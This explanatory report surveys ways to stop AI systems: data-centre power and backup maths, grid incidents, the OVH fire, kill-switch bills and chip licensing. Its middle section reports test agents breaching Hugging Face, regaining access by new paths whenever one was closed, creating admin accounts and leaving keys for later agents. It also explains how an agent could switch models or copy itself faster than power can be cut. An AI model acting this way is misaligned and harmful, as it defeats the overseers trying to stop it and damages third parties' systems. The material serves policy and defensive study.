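| Output of a central UPS | The servers behind it lose grid, battery and generator together | Milliseconds |
| Distribution unit | The racks it feeds go off and the rest continue | Milliseconds for those racks |
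| Single rack | One cabinet goes off | Milliseconds for that cabinet |

The cuts in the last three rows may not work on the first attempt. Many servers have two power cords, each with its own UPS and distribution unit, so someone has to open both paths. If the racks contain batteries, opening the distribution unit only switches the servers to battery power.

### Five minutes of battery and two days of diesel

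Suppose an AI data centre draws 100 megawatts and its batteries can carry the whole load for five minutes. They have to hold

100 MW × 5/60 h ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours.

If the generators burn 0.25 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, 48 hours of running takes

100,000 kW × 48 h × 0.25 L/kWh = 1.2 million litres.

That is 25,000 litres an hour, so a tanker with 30,000 litres would add 72 minutes. Someone who wanted to stop the site from outside could cut the grid feed and turn the tankers away, but would then have to wait two days for the fuel to run out, or four if the operator switched off half the load.

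Disabling the generators as well reduces the wait to minutes. Heat may stop the servers sooner, because the batteries often power the computers but not the chillers, which stay off until the generators start.

### Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. The line belongs to the utility Dominion Energy, and PJM operates the regional grid. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the two companies' preliminary findings.

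The line's protection worked as designed. Breakers disconnected the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. They then reconnected the line several times, as such breakers commonly do in case the fault has cleared, but had to disconnect it again each time. Within about 25 seconds of the first disconnection, data centres dropped 2,970 megawatts of grid load. Just over a minute later they dropped another 1,099 megawatts.

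PJM attributes the second drop to the first. Voltage tends to rise on power lines that suddenly carry much less current, and the rise was large enough to make more data centres switch to backup power. The two drops add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800, possibly because some of the first group had already returned to grid power when the second group left it.

PJM's total load fell by nearly 4%. Power stations were briefly producing more than customers were using, and the surplus sped up their turbines, raising the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The rules allow 30. Some capacitor banks, which raise voltage, disconnected automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. The data centres' owners moved their load back to the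 grid within 30 minutes.

The event was the largest of its kind on PJM's grid, but it had precedents. On 10 July 2024 a failed lightning arrester on another 230-kilovolt line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted no more than 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage in the affected area to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid, and NERC found that the customers' own protection equipment, not the utilities', had disconnected all of it. A similar loss of load followed in February 2025.

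Recovery took much longer in 2024. Owners told NERC that some data centres count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, automatically switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours, and most of those data centres had to be reconnected manually.

### What a sudden disconnection does to the servers and the grid

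In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes what normally happens when a data centre switches to backup power. The UPS starts drawing on its batteries, the generators receive a signal to start, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The findings of PJM and Dominion cover the grid and include little about the servers, so they are not enough to confirm that every site kept computing. But cutting the grid feed is a poor way to stop an AI, because the backup equipment is designed to keep the servers running without it.

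The effect on the grid, on the other hand, is immediate. If a government ordered utilities to disconnect 3,800 megawatts of AI data centres in the same second, operators would face the same surge in frequency and voltage as in Virginia, and other data centres might disconnect in response. Spreading the disconnection over an hour would remove about 63 megawatts a minute, which power stations could adjust to much more easily. The order would also need a plan for reconnecting the data centres, since NERC warns that large loads can cause trouble if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way.

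Grid operators want data centres to stay connected through brief faults. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, considers data centres too sensitive to voltage. Savalia attributes this to the owners' costs, since switching to batteries costs them nothing and a rack losing power costs them a great deal. He still wants the industry to retire the schemes that count voltage dips and keep a site off the grid for hours.

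Texas has had rules on riding through faults since August 2026, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027. They should make accidental disconnections rarer.

### Strasbourg, 10 March 2021

The French company OVH ran four data centres by the Rhine. The fire started in one of them, SBG2, almost simultaneously in a UPS and in its batteries in another room. BEA-RI could not establish the cause. According to DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud's data center fire* (2022), the firefighters found electrical arcs more than a metre long and could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off.

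| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | An alarm sounds in the site's security post |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the electricity distributor |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts SBG2's backup supplies |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts the backup supplies of the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The distributor cuts the grid feed to the whole site |
| 02:14 | SBG2 is ablaze throughout and still has current |
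| 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | The site has no current left, in BEA-RI's account of the firefighting |

OVH's staff first had to disable the generators, which started automatically whenever the grid supply failed. Otherwise, the generators would have put power back into the burning building when the distributor cut the feed.

The site also had no easily accessible switch that cut all the power. The distributor, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux, ruled out operating the substation that fed SBG2 because it belonged to the customer. By the time its crew arrived at 01:27, the fire had also made that substation too dangerous to approach. The crew did not get permission to cut the power at the customer's connection point, and the distributor finally cut the supply by remote control at a substation further upstream.

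Only the batteries could still supply power. BEA-RI reports that there was no precise information on how long they would last, but the distributor estimated about 20 minutes after the other supplies had gone. If the 20 minutes began at 01:50, the batteries would have run out at about 02:10, which roughly fits the firefighters' note of current in the building at 02:14.

The fire service gave a later time for the disconnection. Its report, as quoted in the French press and relayed by Donelan (2022) in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, says the site's supply was effectively disconnected only at 03:28, with current still present in the inverters, the part of each UPS that produces alternating current. Most of the difference would be explained if the distributor recorded when it opened the feed and the firefighters recorded when they considered the site disconnected. BEA-RI's time of 02:30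 falls between the two and is also when firefighters began using water.

The accounts still disagree about whether any current was left on the site at 03:28. BEA-RI says there was none, while the fire service says there was some in the inverters. Batteries that last twenty minutes at full load would have run out by then. However, a battery drains more slowly as the servers it feeds burn or shut down, and one with nothing to supply can stay charged for months. This may be why some equipment was still live, though neither account establishes it.

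Several customers told DatacenterDynamics that their services kept running well into the early hours while the building burned. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, and at the worst point about 3.6 million websites were unavailable. No one was hurt. BEA-RI blames the damage on the slow disconnection, a building that let smoke and flames spread, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a shortage of water.

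The same site had lost power far more easily in November 2017. Both grid feeds and both chains of generators failed, leaving the routing room without power, according to a tweet by OVH's chief executive quoted in Carnino and Marquet (2019). Anyone planning to stop a data centre still has to assume that its backup equipment will work.

### Emergency power-off buttons

An emergency power-off button is the data-centre equivalent of the red button on a factory machine. A typical one opens the breakers between the UPS and the servers, so that neither batteries nor generators can power them. If someone had pressed such a button early in Strasbourg, it could have stopped the servers within a second. The batteries would still have been dangerous, because they keep their charge and the cables between them and the open breakers stay live.

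In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code covers rooms for information technology equipment. A room wired under that article must have a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment and its dedicated air conditioning. This must also disconnect the batteries of any uninterruptible power supply from the equipment they power. Authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily in a fire.

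The article is optional, however. It allows more flexible wiring, for instance under raised floors, if the site meets conditions that include the disconnection controls. Designers who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out. Certain critical sites can also omit it if they have an approved shutdown procedure, qualified staff always available to advise the emergency services, and suitable fire protection. OVH had staff on site and electrical experts on call, but BEA-RI found no prepared emergency procedure for them to follow.

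One mistaken press of the button takes down every service in the room, and DatacenterDynamics reports that data centres commonly have no obvious cut-off switch for this reason. Where there is one, it often uses an energise-to-trip circuit, so a loose wire can't cut power to the room but may stop the button from working.

In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) wrote that it had introduced procedures for cutting the power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could understand them. It said it was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that an emergency in one would not interrupt service to customers in the others. Such cut-offs would also let an operator stop the racks that run a misbehaving AI and keep the rest of the building in service. The operator would need a reliable record of which racks those are, even though software can move an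 AI's work from one rack to another in seconds.

### Sites that make their own electricity

Some AI companies build gas-fired power stations beside their data centres, partly because a new grid connection can take years. If such a station supplies the whole site, the local utility cannot cut the power. Someone would have to open a breaker on the site or close a valve on the gas pipeline, and the people who can do that work for the site's owner, the power station or the gas supplier.

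Closing the gas valve is more effective than it may look, because gas is harder to store than diesel. Turbines that turn 35% of the gas's energy into electricity need about 27,000 cubic metres an hour to produce 100 megawatts. A 48-hour reserve would take up 1.3 million cubic metres at normal pressure, compared with 1,200 cubic metres for diesel. Few sites could store that much gas, so turbines without a second fuel would stop soon after the gas in the pipe ran low. Without a grid connection, the servers would then have only a few minutes of battery power.

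### The shut-off equipment that Texas requires

Texas has made remote disconnection a condition of connecting some large customers to the grid. The Texas Legislature adopted *S.B. No. 6* in 2025 in response to fast-growing demand from large users such as data centres. According to Utility Dive, the law's mandatory programme lets utilities disconnect loads of at least 75 megawatts during "firm load shed", when supply is so short that utilities have to cut customers off. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power during a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept theirs.

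The law leaves out many existing data centres. *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, says the rule applies to non-critical loads connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025.

The equipment could do only part of what is needed to stop an AI, because it disconnects a site from the grid and the site's own batteries and generators then take over. Once the grid operator has used nearly all its other reserves, the law lets it require that a large customer be told to run its backup generators or reduce its load. A data centre can comply by starting its diesel generators, and its servers can keep working. These provisions apply to shortages of electricity, so they do not allow a utility to disconnect a site because an AI in it is dangerous.

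Still, Texas shows that a state can require large data centres to install a switch controlled by someone outside the company. A similar law would have to cover the generators and the output of every UPS to stop the servers as well. Such a law would also let outsiders shut down any hospital records and payment systems in the same building.

### What remains after the power is off

A power cut erases the working memory of a server and its AI chips, so every calculation in progress is lost. The weights, the numbers a model learned in training, survive because the drives that store them keep their contents without power. When the electricity returns, staff can load the weights and start the model again. A training run resumes from its last saved copy. If the system saves one every hour, a power cut sets training back by at most an hour, plus the time to restart.

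Destroying the drives is more permanent than cutting the power, but only for data with no copy elsewhere. Some OVH customers permanently lost data in Strasbourg because their backups were in the same building. A company that runs a widely used AI model typically keeps its weights in several data centres, and cutting the power to one of them sends users to the others. A legal order to the company could cover all the copies it runs.

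Scher and Thiergart (2024) face the same difficulty in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers how countries could check one another's AI projects. Monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every copy, so they suggest strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. They also expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. A power cut at one site might then slow a training run without ending it.

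An AI model can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. A connection of 100 gigabits a second can carry that in 160 seconds, about half of the five minutes that the batteries in the earlier example last. To keep an AI from spreading, the data links therefore have to be cut before the power.

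## Cutting off AI agents on the internet: the Hugging Face breach of 2026

Cutting an AI's power or data links requires knowing where it runs. In July 2026 the security staff of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for download, had to stop an intruder without knowing where it was running. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a long task by itself. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July and found out a day later that its agents were responsible for the breach.

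### How Hugging Face stopped an unknown intruder

The agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. The last came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction. Several monitoring tools had given warnings earlier, but nobody connected the warnings during the attack.

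The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the agents rebuilt their access by another path whenever defenders closed one. Closing the paths one at a time was therefore not enough to keep them out.

Hugging Face also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked credentials (the passwords and digital keys that identify a user to a computer). A stolen key works from any machine until its issuer revokes it, so blocking one attacking computer would have left the key usable from another.

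None of these steps required knowing who the attacker was. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it still did not know which AI model had powered the agents. It had shut them out of its own systems but could not stop them from running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its tests attacked the company's internal network from 13 to 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

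### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that both companies were investigating the same agents, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a company presentation.

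Identification came a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face and four days after the public announcement. Shutting everything down took longer. The dates for OpenAI in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in July | Who acted | What they cut or revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI | Took a compromised internal software server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
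| 13 | Hugging Face | Cut network access |
| 19 | OpenAI | Began stopping the active test runs |
| 20 | OpenAI | Blocked the test from running at all, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and at first denied all outbound network access to the research sandboxes |
| 23 | OpenAI | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
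| 29 | OpenAI | Found and shut down one more saved version |

OpenAI owned the model, ran the computers and had the whole company working on the problem, yet it took six days to find a version it had missed (last row). An outside authority with no inventory of the copies would probably need longer. The shutdown also left the model intact. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had encrypted the main one.

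Ending an agent's run does not remove what the agent has left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to the internal server. The staff therefore had to delete accounts and rebuild machines as well as stop the runs.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. Responders traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to the hacking-skills test that later led to the breach, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the cuts of 5 July, OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company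 missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes that some should have led to an earlier response.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Since the breach, OpenAI has widened its use of monitoring software that reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. When it finds something worrying, the software notifies security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm.

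Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. A de-energise-to-trip circuit works in a similar way, stopping a machine whenever the signal is in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which would work like a watchdog timer that depends on a response from staff. For severe cases, it eventually aims to have a shutdown that needs no human.

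If both half-hours were used in full, an agent would have an hour between the first detection and the pause. On 11 July, the busiest day of the intrusion, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. But Willison notes that they took almost 13 hours to get from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access across several clusters. A pause an hour after the start would have prevented much of that progress.

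OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the test was easy, because OpenAI ran it after the incident and had used its investigation to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The monitors can only raise the alarm, so they help only if staff follow the new rule even when a pause would delay expensive research.

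### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the breach, a government order had led Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

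On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez writes that Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline he cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

This was possible because Fable and Mythos are hosted models. Users don't have the weights and instead send requests to servers that Anthropic controls. When those servers stop responding, every user everywhere loses access at once. The provider can restore access just as easily. After training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order, Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

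The order's merits remain disputed. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the withdrawal did little to keep capable AI from attackers, and it took Mythos away from the defenders who were using it.

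### Downloaded models and agents that can change models

A provider has no such control over a model that people have downloaded, because once the weights are on their own computers, the model runs without contacting its maker. The maker can take down the download page, but this only stops new copies from that source and doesn't affect existing ones.

Hugging Face relied on this independence during its own investigation. Its staff first asked hosted models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. No provider could refuse or interrupt the work, and the same would have applied to an attacker who switched to a model run this way.

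The language model is also only one part of an agent. A separate program stores the goal, the notes and the credentials, sends the model a description of the situation, and carries out the action the model chooses. Switching to another model can be as simple as changing an address in a settings file.

Suppose an agent's program runs on a rented server and can use three models, two hosted by different companies and one downloaded. If the first company discovers what the agent is doing and blocks the account, the program sends the same notes to the second company's model and continues after a few seconds. If that company blocks it too, the program switches to the downloaded model and may work less well. Stopping the agent this way would require cutting off all three models. The company that rents out the server could stop it by shutting down the server, as long as the program has not copied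 itself elsewhere.

### Where someone can interrupt an agent

Perez describes an agent's activity as spread over models, tools, cloud services, users and the systems it acts on, with different people in control of each. He distinguishes soft stops, which reduce an agent's permissions or its access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. He also considers enforcement in the computing hardware. Extended to the electricity supply, the possible places for a cut look like this:

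| Where the cut is made | Who can make it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Whoever operates the agent | The agent, with fewer ways to act |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | The agent, using any other keys it has |
| The system under attack | That system's owner | The agent, which can go elsewhere |
| The agent's program | Whoever controls the computer it runs on | Other copies and anything the agent has started |
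| The model | The provider if it is hosted, otherwise whoever runs each copy | The program, if it can use another model |
| Servers and their network | The cloud company or data-centre operator | Copies at other sites |
| Chips | Their owner, or the issuer of a licence if the chips need one | Agents on other chips |
| Electricity | The site's operator, with help from the utility | Servers on batteries and generators |

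Cuts near the top are quick and precise and do little harm to others, but an agent that holds several keys, or can find new ones, may get around them. Cuts near the bottom work regardless of what the software does, if someone has found the right machines, but they also stop every other customer's work on those machines. Hugging Face could cut only its own systems and credentials. OpenAI controlled every place from the tools to the servers, and used several together.

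An agent might resist being cut off, which is another reason to have more than one place to cut the connection. Perez reviews theoretical work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that some AI systems that learn by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them, or to seek them out. Other results suggest that useful qualities in an agent, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with a stop button. Perez concludes that laws should require controls outside the agent that work without its cooperation. The July agents repeatedly got around their restrictions, though OpenAI says they were pursuing a better test score. That differs from resisting shutdown for its own sake, but it leaves a defender with much the same problem, because an agent may look for another path when one is closed.

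Existing law has little on who should make these cuts. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. Perez wants a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at each place where it can be halted, and an emergency public power over the infrastructure that agents run on.

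He also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he analyzed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop physical and agentic systems, and the legal authority to stop deepfakes, fraud and similar harms. The 80% is a poor guide to how often people manage to stop an AI, because a system stopped before it does harm may never enter a database of harms.

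### The kill-switch bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

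According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers a system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the company runs it, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could issue an emergency order if such a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage could also trigger an order.

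The order would have to be proportionate. Officials might first tell the company to restrict users, reduce computing power or disable one capability before considering a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the weights and records, and it might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Government staff would not have their own switch, but they could inspect the site afterwards to check that the company had complied.

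Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. His objection blocked the request but did not defeat the bill.

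A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). WLRN thought substantive action was unlikely soon because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators gave a similar assessment of the bills before them. Perez writes in the 4 October version of his article that Congress has still not enacted a federal system for stopping AI.

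Supporters of a kill switch law argue that the power to shut down an AI system should not depend on a company's goodwill. Lieu argues, as reported in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a means of shutting down their systems, even as those systems begin to handle financial transactions and transport. The June withdrawal supports a different argument for a law. The government used export controls to force the withdrawal, but a statute with listed triggers and graduated orders could have given both sides clearer rules, and might have allowed a narrower restriction than taking the models away from everyone.

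Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. The objection is stronger against a broad duty on every advanced model than against the House bill, whose thresholds would exclude nearly all such products. Mistakenly shutting down one of the few models still covered could interrupt many services at once, which is presumably why the House bill provides for backups.

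The same thresholds would exclude a model that someone downloads and runs at home, because that person is not a company with $500 million in revenue. The prototype that drove most of the July attack had no outside users and earned nothing, so the bill would have covered it only if the law counted it as part of a product that had users and revenue.

An emergency order also has to be sent to a specific company. Between 13 and 20 July, Homeland Security would have had no obvious company to send one to, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried out the attack. The House bill's duty to report AI incidents to the government might have shortened the search if it had applied to what OpenAI found on 5 July, when agents had already taken over one of OpenAI's internal servers.

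## Off switches built into AI chips

A government order to shut down an AI has to reach a company able and willing to carry it out. With an operating licence built into AI chips, each chip would instead run only as long as an outside body kept renewing its permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such a licence. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the licence as a proposal, although CNAS says some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

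### From the key to the counter

CNAS wants every high-performance data-centre chip to have a security module, a small protected circuit that can block the rest of the chip. The module would check that the chip's built-in software is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require a licence, that the licence is valid. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence and renew it periodically. A typical design works in four steps:

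1. The factory stores two keys in each chip: a secret one that identifies the chip, and the issuer's public key.
2. The issuer writes a permit for that chip, covering a set time or amount of computation, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
3. The module checks that the signature is valid and that the permit is new and meant for this chip. It then sets a counter to the permitted amount.
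4. The counter runs down as the chip works, and each new permit resets it. If it reaches zero, the module stops the chip or slows it drastically.

A permit that counts operations limits how much work an AI can do before the chip stops, but how long it lasts depends on the chip's speed. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, a permit for 6 × 10²⁰ operations lasts about a week at full speed and two weeks at half speed. Someone who needs the AI off by a certain date therefore needs a permit that counts time.

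### A licence and a stop command

The licence works like a watchdog timer in that the chip stops when messages stop arriving, whereas a remote stop command has to reach the chip to work.

| Event | Chip with a seven-day licence | Chip with a remote stop command |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer wants a stop and the link works | Stops when its permit runs out | Stops within seconds |
| The issuer wants a stop and the link is down | Stops when its permit runs out | Keeps running |
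| The link fails by accident | Stops when its permit runs out, unless someone delivers a new one another way | Keeps running |

Cutting a data centre's links to keep an AI's weights from leaving would therefore also help stop chips that need a licence to run. An operator relying on a stop command would have to send it and confirm that it had worked before cutting the links. A stop command is much faster than a licence when everything works, and a chip could have both.

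### Seven days or one hour

If the issuer refuses to renew a seven-day permit, the chip can run for up to seven more days. More generally, if a permit lasts for a time *L* and is renewed every *r*, a chip has between *L* − *r* and *L* left to run after a refusal. It has the same amount left if the issuer's computers break down, so a shorter permit would stop chips sooner after a refusal but leave less time to repair the computers before working chips shut off.

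| | Seven-day permit, renewed daily | One-hour permit, renewed every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Running time after a refusal | 6 to 7 days | 50 to 60 minutes |
| Breakdown that every chip can outlast | 6 days | 50 minutes |
| Permits a second for a million chips | About 12 | About 1,700 |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were there for less than five days, so refusing to renew seven-day permits from the start of the break-in would not have stopped them in time. One-hour permits would have run out soon enough, but every user would need the issuer to be available at all times. An issuer that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If those hours came all at once, every licensed chip would be off for about eight of them.

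A second issuer would make a breakdown less likely, but then both would have to refuse to renew a chip's permit before the chip stopped. Regulators could also limit short permits to chips that train or test the most powerful models. Even an hour is long enough for a model to copy itself over a fast connection. If the copy runs on licensed chips elsewhere, the issuer can stop those too, but only after someone has found them.

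### What chips can already do

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features a licence needs. Apple uses these features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing AI chips with certain common security features could support a licence within a year, through an update to their built-in software. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated that the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024).

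Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives each of its data-centre chips a digital certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. The company's Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay in a report that the chip signs. Nvidia can use the delay to estimate roughly where the chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if Nvidia's server receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A longer delay doesn't necessarily mean the chip is farther away, because a slow network can also cause it.

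These chips can therefore already prove their identity. Fleet Intelligence does not add a permit, and it cannot disable a chip, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Installing it was optional at first, but in late 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to install it.

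### OpenAI's proposal and Nvidia Sentry

AI companies also want hardware switches that they control themselves. *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for them at a conference in September 2025. Ho argued that most safety work happens in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric of AI clusters, the layer that coordinates work across many chips. He also wanted sensors in the chips to detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use. Ho did not explain in the talk how the switches would work.

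A year later Nvidia announced Sentry, a product that monitors AI agents from separate hardware. Nvidia (2026) describes a server in which the agents' programs run on ordinary processors and can reach the AI model only through a BlueField-4, a separate unit with its own processor. Sentry runs on this unit, checks the agents' requests against rules, and inspects the memory of the environment in which they run. Nvidia claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. Because the unit does not depend on the main computer's software, it should keep working even if an agent takes over that computer.

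Sentry cuts off an agent's access. The model can keep serving other users, and the agent's program may keep running without a model to direct it. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* therefore calls Sentry a safety net "rather than a universal 'off switch'". Sentry also has no effect on agents running on servers that lack the unit.

The server's operator writes the rules. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour. Its response time in milliseconds is counted only from the moment it recognises that behaviour. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue after a monitoring alert, and a faster switch would not have changed their advice.

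### Bills to track chips, and perhaps to license them

In the United States, the legislation closest to passing would track chips but not turn them off. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat chip smuggling to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, and these might include periodic location checks. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

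The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence already does much of what the bill would require, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

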